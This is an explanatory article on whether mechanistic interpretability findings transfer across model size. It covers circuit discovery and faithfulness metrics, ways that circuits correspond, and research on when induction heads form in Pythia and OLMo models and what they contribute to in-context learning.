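# Do interpretability findings transfer across model size? Circuits, capacity, induction heads and grokking

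## Circuits, model size and what counts as transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Much of the research uses small networks, and researchers hope that their findings also hold in the far larger language models that the public uses. Whether they do depends partly on the evidence and partly on what counts as transfer, since two networks can be alike in one way and differ in another.

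### From prompt to prediction

The networks discussed here are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Given "The keys on the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", because the subject is the plural "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this prompt to introduce circuit analysis.

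The pieces of text are called tokens. A token is often a whole word with the space before it, so the prompt is about five tokens. Less common words can be split into several tokens. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token after a space but two ("R" and "alph") at the start of a paragraph. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Pythia-1.4B, one of a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, has 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, according to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026). Each layer's computation depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Pythia-1.4B has 1.4 billion parameters in total.

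A standard layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which transform the vector at each position separately. In the example, the information that the subject is plural enters at the second token, "keys", but the model makes its prediction at the fifth, so one or more attention heads have to carry that information across.

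Each component adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total at each position is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLP blocks so far. After the last layer the model converts the total at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each component put into it. A researcher can also swap one component's contribution for some other value and let the rest of the computation run as before.

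Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right tokens more likely. In the Pythia family, each step covers 2,097,152 tokens (*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, 2026), so a full run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies, of each model, taken at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and at every thousandth step from 1,000 on. A researcher can estimate when the heads that help predict "are" appeared by looking for them at different checkpoints, such as steps 1,000 and 10,000.

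### Finding and testing a circuit

The idea of a circuit comes from work on image recognition, where *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used the word for a set of features, such as curve detectors, and the weights that link them. Researchers who study language models often work with coarser parts. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each node to every later one that receives its output. A circuit is then a subset of these nodes and edges that carries out a particular task, ideally the smallest subset that does.

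Researchers find a circuit by interfering with the model. In ablation, they remove or overwrite a component's output to see what the model loses. The crudest form sets the output to zero, which can push the network into states that never occur in ordinary use, so performance drops even when the component was irrelevant. Mean ablation substitutes an average over many prompts. Hanna and colleagues prefer activation patching, which takes the replacement from a second, "corrupted" prompt that differs in one respect. In this example, the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", after which "is" should be more likely than "are". If pasting a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run makes "are" less likely, the head was carrying information about whether the subject is plural.

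Testing every edge this way is slow. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 32,491 edges. So Hanna and colleagues estimate each edge's effect from gradients, which measure how much the result changes when the edge's value changes slightly. They aim for circuits that contain 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

That percentage is the circuit's faithfulness. To measure it, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but gives every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted run. Call the resulting task score m. Let b be the full model's score on the clean prompt and b′ its score on the corrupted one. Then

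faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

In this invented example, the task score is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". On the clean prompt, the full model assigns them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.10, so b = 0.60. On the corrupted prompt, it assigns 0.15 and 0.55, so b′ = −0.40. With only the circuit intact, the clean prompt yields 0.62 and 0.17, so m = 0.45. Faithfulness is (0.45 + 0.40) / (0.60 + 0.40) = 0.85.

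A circuit with every edge scores 1 and an empty one scores 0, but scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. If m had been 0.70, faithfulness would have been 1.10, which can happen when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports values much further from 1, 0.20 and 3.48, for a Pythia model's circuits on two types of sentence with misleading openings.

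Comparing faithfulness between model sizes requires particular care. Suppose a much smaller model barely manages the task, with b = 0.05 and b′ = −0.05. The denominator is then 0.10 instead of 1.00, so a fluctuation of 0.02 in m, which would move the first model's faithfulness by 0.02, moves the small model's by 0.20. Barez and colleagues warn that scores of this type become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero, which is most likely in small models.

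*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) shows that circuit size, task accuracy and faithfulness can all change with model size. On its main task, circuits kept 29–32% of the edges in Pythia-70M and only 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4B. But the intact Pythia-70M answered correctly only 30–67% of the time, depending on how common the tokens were, while every larger model reached at least 92.9%. Judged by accuracy, the circuits in Pythia-1.4B matched their model slightly better than those in Pythia-70M did, preserving 83–94% of its accuracy. They matched it worse by KL divergence, which compares all the output probabilities and not only the top answer, departing about twice as far from the intact model.

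The optimal circuit also depends partly on the ablation method, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). One reason is that patching misses any component whose output is the same for both prompts in a pair (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For example, a head that detects that a verb should come next would behave identically after "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Patching would leave this head out of the circuit even though the model may well need it, while mean ablation could catch it. A circuit that matches a model's correct answers also may not reproduce its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tried several fixes, including different replacement values and putting omitted components back, and still found large gaps between circuit and model on a much-studied name-completion task.

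### Why researchers start small

The most obvious reason to study small models is that larger ones have more edges to test, and each test takes longer. Small models are also easier to explain in full. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, when GPT-3 had 96 layers. They hoped to find simple patterns that would also appear in larger networks, but acknowledged that they had left out the MLP blocks, which hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

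Olah and colleagues had already proposed universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called the claim speculative and their own evidence for it anecdotal, since it consisted of a handful of low-level detectors that recurred in several vision networks. If the strongest form of the claim holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, whereas if it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where only some lessons carry over. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that without universality, each new language model needs its own independent effort.

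Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They find reasonable support for the weak version and much less for the strong one, where the evidence comes largely from similarity measures that have proved fragile.

A small model's circuit might at least help locate the corresponding one in a larger model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tested this on two model families and six tasks by learning a mapping from component scores in the smaller model to a circuit in the larger one. The predicted circuits were often faithful, and a few were more faithful than circuits found by searching the larger model directly. Results were worse for the harder pairs of models. This is good evidence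 that small models can save search time, but weaker evidence that the two circuits work alike, since the method optimises for faithfulness and a faithful circuit can still have parts that do different jobs from those in the smaller model's circuit.

### Five respects in which circuits can correspond

Researchers identify a head by its layer and its number within the layer, for instance layer 3, head 1. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so the same head can have different numbers in two models. It is also unreasonable to require that two circuits share all their edges. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of a single task inside a single model and found average overlaps from 0.30 to 0.66, where 1 means that the highest-ranked edges are identical. A similar overlap between two models of different sizes is therefore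 only weak evidence against transfer.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways circuits can correspond, instead of asking only whether they are the same.

For a finding to transfer, the two models must at least correspond in *function*, meaning that each has a component that does the same job. For example, both might have a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one (in "the cabinet", it attends from "cabinet" to "the"). An attention pattern alone does not establish function, because a head can attend to a token without affecting the prediction, so ablation or patching is also needed.

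*Position* can be absolute or relative. Previous-token heads in layer 3 of two models share an absolute position. If one is in layer 3 of a 6-layer model and the other is in layer 12 of a 24-layer model, they share only a relative position, halfway through the layers.

*Time of development* refers to when a component appears during training. If previous-token heads appear in both models after about 2 billion tokens, the models correspond in this respect, regardless of where the heads are in each model.

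*Relation* concerns how components connect. Suppose the text runs "The keys on the cabinet are old. The keys". An induction head at the second "keys" attends to "on", the word after the first "keys", and copies it, raising the probability that "on" comes next. It usually relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records in the vector at "on" that the preceding word was "keys". Two models correspond in relation if both connect the two heads this way.

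*Configuration* concerns the weights themselves. For each head in a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly the weights favour attending to matching tokens and how strongly they favour copying. When they plotted the two measures against each other, all the induction heads fell into one corner. A second model would match the first in configuration if its induction heads fell into the same corner.

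Circuits in models of different sizes can match in some respects and differ in others. For example, a 6-layer and a 24-layer model might both form a previous-token head in layer 3 after 2 billion tokens. The two heads would match in function, timing and absolute position, but not in relative position, since one is halfway up its model and the other an eighth of the way. Trott found a similar split in four sizes of Pythia, whose previous-token heads were much more consistent in when they formed than in where.

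Trott regards only similarity of function as strictly necessary for two circuits to be of the same kind, and treats similarity in other respects as further evidence. He argues that these comparisons would matter even if automated tools could find the circuits in any new model on demand, because people would still need a vocabulary for how the circuits resemble one another. Such tools would also need access to the model's weights, which outside researchers usually lack for the models that most people use.

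### Three things called scale

When researchers say a finding survives "at scale", they may mean any of three things, one of which is parameter count. A model can gain parameters through more layers, wider vectors or both. Extra layers give attention heads more chances to build on one another's output, while extra width reduces superposition, where a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

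The amount of training matters separately from model size, because a small model late in its run may contain a circuit that a larger model early in its run still lacks. Training is better measured in tokens than in steps, since the number of tokens per step differs between projects. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers Pythia models, which train on about 2 million tokens per step, and a set of GPT-2 models, which train on 0.5 million. By step 1,000, the Pythia models have trained on about 2 billion tokens and the GPT-2 models on 0.5 billion.

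Architecture and data usually change with size as well. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which only some of the MLP parameters act on any given token. Production models are also trained further after pretraining. If a circuit is present in a small research model but absent from one of these models, any of these differences might be the reason.

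EleutherAI built Pythia to separate such factors. Models of every size see the same data in the same order (*Pythia*, 2023), so a difference between Pythia-70M and Pythia-1.4B cannot come from the training text. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses Pythia to compare sizes and the open model OLMo-2 to check results on a different design. It does not place OLMo-2 on the same scaling axis, because OLMo-2 differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and training schedule.

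Even the Pythia models differ in more than size. Each trains on about 300 billion tokens, so the smaller models get far more training relative to their size, from about 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 14-million-parameter model down to about 25 for the 12-billion one. The same kind of head can also form in different layers in two runs that share an architecture and data but start from different random parameters. Trott compared nine such runs at each of four sizes. A researcher with only one small model and one large one can't tell whether a difference between them comes from size or from the random starting parameters.

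## When induction heads form in models of different sizes

Induction heads are a good first test of transfer across scale because researchers have found them in both two-layer and 40-layer models. If they also form at the same point in training in models of every size, researchers can use a small model to learn when to look for them in a large one.

### How two heads complete a repeated sequence

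When token A has been followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. For example, in "Ada Birk opened the door. Ada", A is "Ada" and B is "Birk". If each word and the full stop count as one token, the first "Ada" is at position 1, "Birk" is at position 2 and the second "Ada" is at position 7.

The process starts with a previous-token head in an earlier layer. At position 2, this head attends to position 1 and adds information about that token to the residual stream, so the vector at "Birk" now also records that the preceding token was "Ada". The head does the same at every position, so the vector at "opened" records that the preceding token was "Birk".

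The induction head is in a later layer. Like any attention head, it computes a query from the position it is working on and a key from each position it could attend to. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j),

where x_i and x_j are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are matrices of learned weights. The induction head's query at position 7 represents the current token, "Ada". Its keys represent the token *before* each position, which is available because the previous-token head has put it there. Only position 2 matches. The head therefore attends to "Birk" and copies it to position 7, and the logit for "Birk" goes up.

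A standard one-layer transformer can't do this. In the first layer, the vector at position 2 contains only "Birk" and perhaps its position, so its key would be the same if the text had begun "Bob Birk". A head at position 7 could find position 1, where the token is also "Ada", but copying from there would only produce "Ada" again. A previous-token head in the same layer would not help, because heads in the same layer can't read each other's output.

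*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second induction mechanism in GPT-2. At position 7, an earlier head attends to the previous "Ada" and copies its *position*, 1. The induction head then shifts that number forward by one and attends to position 2. This mechanism performs the same function through a different relation between the heads, and it only works in models that add position information to the residual stream.

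The two heads can also depend on other parts of the model. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the circuit in a 127-million-parameter model. A previous-token head needs something that is the same at every position to attend one step back regardless of the words, and in this model the first layer's MLP block supplied it as a constant vector. Setting that block's output to zero reduced the share of attention that one previous-token head gave to the preceding token from 0.99 to 0.03. It also reduced the score of an induction head that relied on that head from 0.70 to 0.03.

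That second score is the usual test for induction heads, the prefix-matching score. A researcher generates a sequence of n random tokens, often 50, and repeats it once. For each token in the second copy, the score takes the attention that a head gives to the token that followed the first occurrence, and averages:

score = (1/n) × Σ α(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n,

where α(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. With n = 50, the token at position 51 is a repeat of the one at position 1, so the head should attend to position 2. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by knowing which words tend to go together.

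### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers at successive points in training and reported that induction heads form at about the same time in small and large models. The small models had one to six layers, and the largest series ran from a 4-layer model with 13 million parameters to a 40-layer model with 13 billion. In every model with more than one layer, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the large models, that was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training.

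Two other things changed in the same window. The first was in-context learning, the model's ability to use information in the prompt to predict better without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, where loss is the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats before the window to about 0.4 after it, which means that the model then typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The difference stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. The evidence on how much of this improvement comes from induction heads is weaker for large models.

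The second change was a visible bump in the overall loss curve during the window. A loss curve normally falls steeply and then flattens, and the bump was the only place where the flattening was not steady. Most changes in a model's abilities are too small to show up on the curve, because it averages over a huge number of tokens. The one-layer model had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

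One-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend a position's key with the key of the position before it:

new k_j = σ(a) k_j + (1 − σ(a)) k_(j−1),

where a is a number that the head learns and σ(a) lies between 0 and 1. If σ(a) is 0.5, the key at "Birk" is half "Birk" and half "Ada", so a single head can find the token that came after "Ada" without any help from an earlier layer. If the timing of the change depends on how hard the circuit is to build, smeared keys should bring it forward. They did. The one-layer model now gained the in-context learning it had lacked, and the two-layer model gained it earlier than before. This is the best evidence that the circuit itself sets the timing, but Olsson and colleagues presented smeared-key results only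 for these two sizes.

The evidence about size is limited because models that shared a dataset saw the same tokens in the same order, and each model was trained only once. Something in the text at around 3 billion tokens could in principle have triggered the change in all of them at the same point. Olsson and colleagues partly addressed this by training another set of small models on books alone, which went through the change in the same way, but they had no such check for the large models.

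The large models also had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones, and the number of training steps doubled from one snapshot to the next. One snapshot fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion or later, so a large model that formed its induction heads at 2.3 billion tokens would look much like one that formed them at 4.2 billion. The results rule out a tenfold difference in timing between model sizes, but not a difference of less than about twofold.

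### A formula that leaves out model size

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) tried to use the training set-up to predict when induction heads form. They trained GPT-2-style models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, varying the batch size (the number of sequences per update) and the context size (the number of tokens per sequence). They also included six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and defined the moment of formation as the point where the first segment met the second. This is when the score starts to rise and the heads are still weak.

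Across the 35 models that formed induction heads, the best fit was

updates = e^13.26 / (batch^0.37 × context^0.62).

Multiplying by the number of tokens per update gives the number of tokens:

tokens = e^13.26 × batch^0.63 × context^0.38.

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Each update is better with the larger batch, but not twice as good. The token count at which induction heads form therefore depends on batch size, even for a fixed model size.

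Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The formula gives

e^13.26 / (1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62) ≈ 390 updates,

and 390 updates of about 2.1 million tokens come to 0.8 billion tokens. This applies to Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B alike, because model size does not appear in the formula. When Aoyama and colleagues included it, its exponent was −0.003, far from statistically significant (p = 0.97).

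The correlation between the predicted and observed number of tokens was 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the product of batch size and context size, which varied enormously between runs. The formula still did very well on a harder test, which fitted it to 80% of the models and predicted the number of *updates* for the rest. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on which models were held out.

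The finding on model size is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of −0.13 to 0.125. The largest model has about 140 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the data are consistent with it needing anywhere from about half to nearly twice as many updates as the smallest. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models, whose nearest checkpoints to step 390 are at steps 256 and 512. These results, like those of Olsson and colleagues, rule out a large effect of size but not a modest one.

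Experiments by Fittschen and colleagues provide an independent check of the formula. Their 127-million-parameter model uses a different architecture (Llama) and its own tokenizer, and it trains on batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The formula predicts that induction heads will form at about 39 million tokens. Starting from random weights, the model formed them between about 15 and 30 million words, or 21 to 42 million tokens.

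The formula is much less accurate for the models of Olsson and colleagues. For their batches of about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, it predicts that induction heads form after roughly 0.4 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the lowest figure they report. One possible reason is that their context is four times as long as the longest used to fit the formula. Aoyama and colleagues point out that longer contexts contain more repetition to learn from but also make the right earlier token harder to find, so the benefit of longer contexts may not continue indefinitely. Another possible reason is that Olsson and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which would slow early development. The formula seems reliable for set-ups like those used to fit it, but it shouldn't be used to predict when induction heads form in a production model with a far longer context.

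### Why the published dates disagree

Two other results appear to conflict with a formula that ignores model size. One is from Trott's study of previous-token heads in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. For each training run, he tracked the head that gave the most attention to the preceding token in a set of English stories. That attention began to rise between about steps 512 and 2,000 at every size, but in larger models it rose earlier and more steeply and reached a higher peak.

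The effect is statistically clear but small. A curve based on training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation across all the runs. A shift that small would fall well within Aoyama and colleagues' confidence interval. The two studies also measured different heads, and when previous-token heads form earlier, induction heads do not necessarily form earlier by the same amount. Trott measured only attention patterns, so his results don't establish when the heads began to affect predictions.

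The second result involves a much larger gap. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared three models that use about 1 billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as much as to other tokens on average. By that measure, OLMo 1B had no induction circuit until 23 billion tokens into training, nearly 30 times the formula's figure for Pythia.

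| Source | Models | What counts as formation | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Up to 13 billion parameters | Abrupt rise in prefix-matching scores | 2.5 to 5 |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | Start of the rise in the best head's score | About 0.8 (formula) |
| Trott | Pythia, 14 to 410 million | Start of the rise in previous-token attention | About 1 to 4 |
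| Xu | Pythia 1B | Three heads with a ratio of 50 or more | By 6.3 |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | Three heads with a ratio of 50 or more | By 23 |
| Xu | OLMoE | Three heads with a ratio of 50 or more | By 20 (first checkpoint) |

Different thresholds and sparse checkpoints explain nearly all of the disagreement about when induction heads form in Pythia. The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia 1B had a ratio of 0.2 at 0.5 billion tokens, 3.9 at 1.1 billion and 172 at 6.3 billion, and Xu's main analysis used no checkpoint between the last two. To check how high the ratio can go by chance, Xu also measured the model at step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, when one head had already reached 125. Induction head formation could therefore be dated to about 0.8 billion tokens, when the ratio began to rise; to 2.1 billion or slightly earlier, when the first strong head appeared; or to 6.3 billion, the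 first checkpoint in the main analysis at which Xu could count three strong heads.

The figure for OLMo 1B also depends partly on how heads are counted, because it marks when a third head passed the threshold. Of the three heads in the finished model's circuit, one had passed by the earliest available checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, and two had passed by 10 billion. OLMo 1B trains on about as many tokens per update as Pythia, so the formula would put the start of the rise below 1 billion tokens, before the first available checkpoint. Aoyama and colleagues left the OLMo family out of their study for this reason. The date for OLMoE is even less informative, because its circuit already had five heads at its first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

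Some of the gap is probably real. Pythia 1B had at least five strong heads by 6.3 billion tokens, whereas OLMo 1B didn't have three until 23 billion and never reached five. The two models are about the same size, so parameter count doesn't explain OLMo 1B's delay.

The training text may affect when induction heads form. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training samples contributed most to induction heads in four Pythia models, from 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models through the period when the heads form. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form earlier. Removing or repeating randomly chosen samples made almost no difference. The influential samples contained a lot of repetition, as in XML, LaTeX and database records.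 The heads ended up about equally strong either way, so the choice of text mainly affected how quickly they formed.

Aoyama and colleagues found something similar when they varied how many of the training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the scores climb faster and higher, but did not significantly change when they began to climb. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where over 95% of passages contained no repeated pair, induction heads never formed. This helps explain why thresholds matter so much when the data differ, since two models can start to form induction heads at the same time, but the one trained on less repetitive text will take longer to reach a ratio of 50.

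These results support the view that induction heads form at a similar point in training across model sizes, provided that the models train in similar ways. Changing the batch size or data can affect the timing more than changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100. The question remains open for models well above 13 billion parameters, where public checkpoints from the first few billion tokens of training are scarce.

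### The same function in different heads

Although the timing is stable, the heads in the circuit change during training. Xu compared the heads that passed the threshold when the circuit first appeared with those that passed it at the end. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE. These circuits have only a few heads, so a single head can change the overlap a lot, but it stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu tried thresholds from 30 to 100.

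Overlap can be low because new heads join the circuit or because early ones drop out. In OLMo 1B, heads joined and none left. In OLMoE and Pythia 1B, strong heads also dropped out. The two leading induction heads in OLMoE's first available checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end. In Pythia 1B, a head that was nearly the strongest at first, with a ratio of 164, fell to about the threshold, while another that was absent from the early circuit reached 113.

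Xu then ablated the heads that had declined. Removing three of them from Pythia 1B early in training cut its accuracy on repeated random pairs by 10.2 percentage points, but removing the same heads at the end of training made no meaningful difference. By then they had become attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token whatever the text.

The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token (the first "Ada") instead of the token after it. Removing one of them at the end of training still cut accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop given that OLMoE's final accuracy on this artificial test was only about 4–5%. Removing another duplicate-token head, which had never been an induction head, had about the same effect. The standard two-head circuit doesn't use a duplicate-token head, though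 the alternative mechanism in GPT-2 does. Xu's ablations show that these heads contribute to induction in OLMoE, but not how.

Xu found about two-thirds of each model's final induction heads within the first 2% of training, so researchers can start looking for them in an early checkpoint, which takes little compute to reach. But some of the heads they identify at that point will later do something else. Screening heads by their attention patterns can also miss contributing heads at any stage. Each of the three models had only one training run, so Xu's results are better evidence that turnover happens than of how much to expect in another model.

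Which heads become induction heads also differs between runs of the same model. Fittschen and colleagues trained their 12-layer model three times from the same random starting weights in the attention and MLP layers, but changed the embeddings (the vectors that stand for each token), the order of the data and the tokenizer. Induction heads formed in all three runs. In total, 12 of the model's 144 heads became induction heads, each in only one run. Previous-token heads overlapped only slightly more between runs, at 0.14.

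The positions of induction heads became predictable only when the model already contained a circuit. Fittschen and colleagues first trained a model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its embeddings and output layer and retrained it with three different seeds. The induction heads were in nearly the same places each time, with an average overlap of 0.83, and the heads that all three runs shared had formed in the first round of training. The team also wrote an induction circuit by hand into an otherwise random model, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. After 30 million words of further training, this model predicted text as well as the one that had kept its trained layers, and much better than one that started from fully random weights.

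If two training runs of the same small model have no induction heads in the same positions, there is no reason to expect a larger model to have them in those positions either. A researcher can use a small model to estimate when the induction function will appear in a larger one with a similar training set-up, but has to search for the heads again in each model, and preferably at each checkpoint.

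## What induction heads do in larger models

Induction heads form in both small and large models and appear about equally strong in each. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured prefix-matching scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found little change with size. These scores are measured on random tokens, so a high score doesn't establish how much a model relies on these heads when it reads ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, but the evidence is much stronger for small models than for large ones.

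### The evidence at each size

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence for two claims, a modest one and a bold one.

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

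The causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads in models with one to six layers. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the time they formed until the end of training. MLP blocks make such results harder to interpret, because some in-context learning may come from attention heads and MLP blocks working together. For example, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70M, zeroing the strongest induction head changed a copying score by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP block in the same layer changed it by 2.16. The model clearly needs more than attention to copy, but this doesn't make the MLP block the copying mechanism, because the block is a far larger component than one head.

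Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models. They estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. Testing the 13-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 10,000 times as much compute as testing the 13-million-parameter one.

Removing heads one at a time could give misleading results because another head may do the same job. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they altered the training data. In Pythia-14M, the induction scores of nearly all heads moved in the same direction, while in Pythia-160M some heads' scores rose as others fell.

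### Why a constant score is weak evidence

For large models, the argument rests mainly on the in-context learning score, which is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500. This score settles near 0.4 nats at every size, and more than 75% of it appears while induction heads are forming. Measuring at other token positions makes little difference. If induction heads produce nearly all of the 0.4 nats in a small model, the simplest explanation for the same score in a large one is that they produce it there too.

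However, the score measures only the difference between two losses, not how low they are. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, and they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 at token 50 to 3.6 at token 500, while a large model's falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Both score 0.4, but the large model has already made the easy gains by token 50. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the remaining improvement is probably harder and may require additional mechanisms. The same problem arises within one training run, because the loss at token 50 keeps falling long after the score levels off.

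They also described a rival hypothesis. Induction heads are only one kind of "composition head", a head that builds on an earlier head's output, and a larger model has room for more such combinations. If all composition heads form during the same phase change, then above some model size the other kinds could together contribute more than induction heads do. The score would still jump when induction heads appear, so the timing can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

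### Induction heads that translate and classify

If induction heads do drive most in-context learning in large models, they must do more than repeat exact sequences. Olsson and colleagues suggested that they complete patterns approximately. If B* followed A* earlier in the text, a later A that resembles A* would lead the model to predict a B that resembles B*.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes examples of induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. When the model processed a sentence in English, French and German, one head, in layer 7 of 40, attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to the next word in the current one, even where the word order differed. Another head handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit.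 At the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category. Both heads also passed the usual test for induction heads on repeated random tokens, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94.

These examples make the broad hypothesis plausible, but Olsson and colleagues picked them by hand and did not remove the heads to test whether translation or classification got worse. The translation head did not always raise the score of the right word directly, and they guessed that later layers processed its output further. They also noticed that models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads that attend like induction heads but make the attended token *less* likely, so it is harder to infer what a head does from an induction-like attention pattern in larger models.

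### Which heads matter for few-shot tasks

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", the model should answer "late". An induction head can't supply that answer by copying, because "late" isn't in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry information about the task, in this case "give the opposite". To find them, they first average a head's output over many correct prompts for the task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer reveal the task, insert the averaged output ā, and see how far the right answer y recovers:

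FV score = p(y | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā) − p(y | shuffled prompt).

If the shuffled prompt gives "late" a probability of 0.05 and inserting ā raises it to 0.15, the head's score for that prompt is 0.10.

The 12 models were seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. The 45 tasks included antonyms, translation, country capitals, sentiment and picking an item from a list. Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to identify function-vector heads and the other 19 to test the effects of ablation. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. They applied mean ablation to 1% to 20% of a model's heads.

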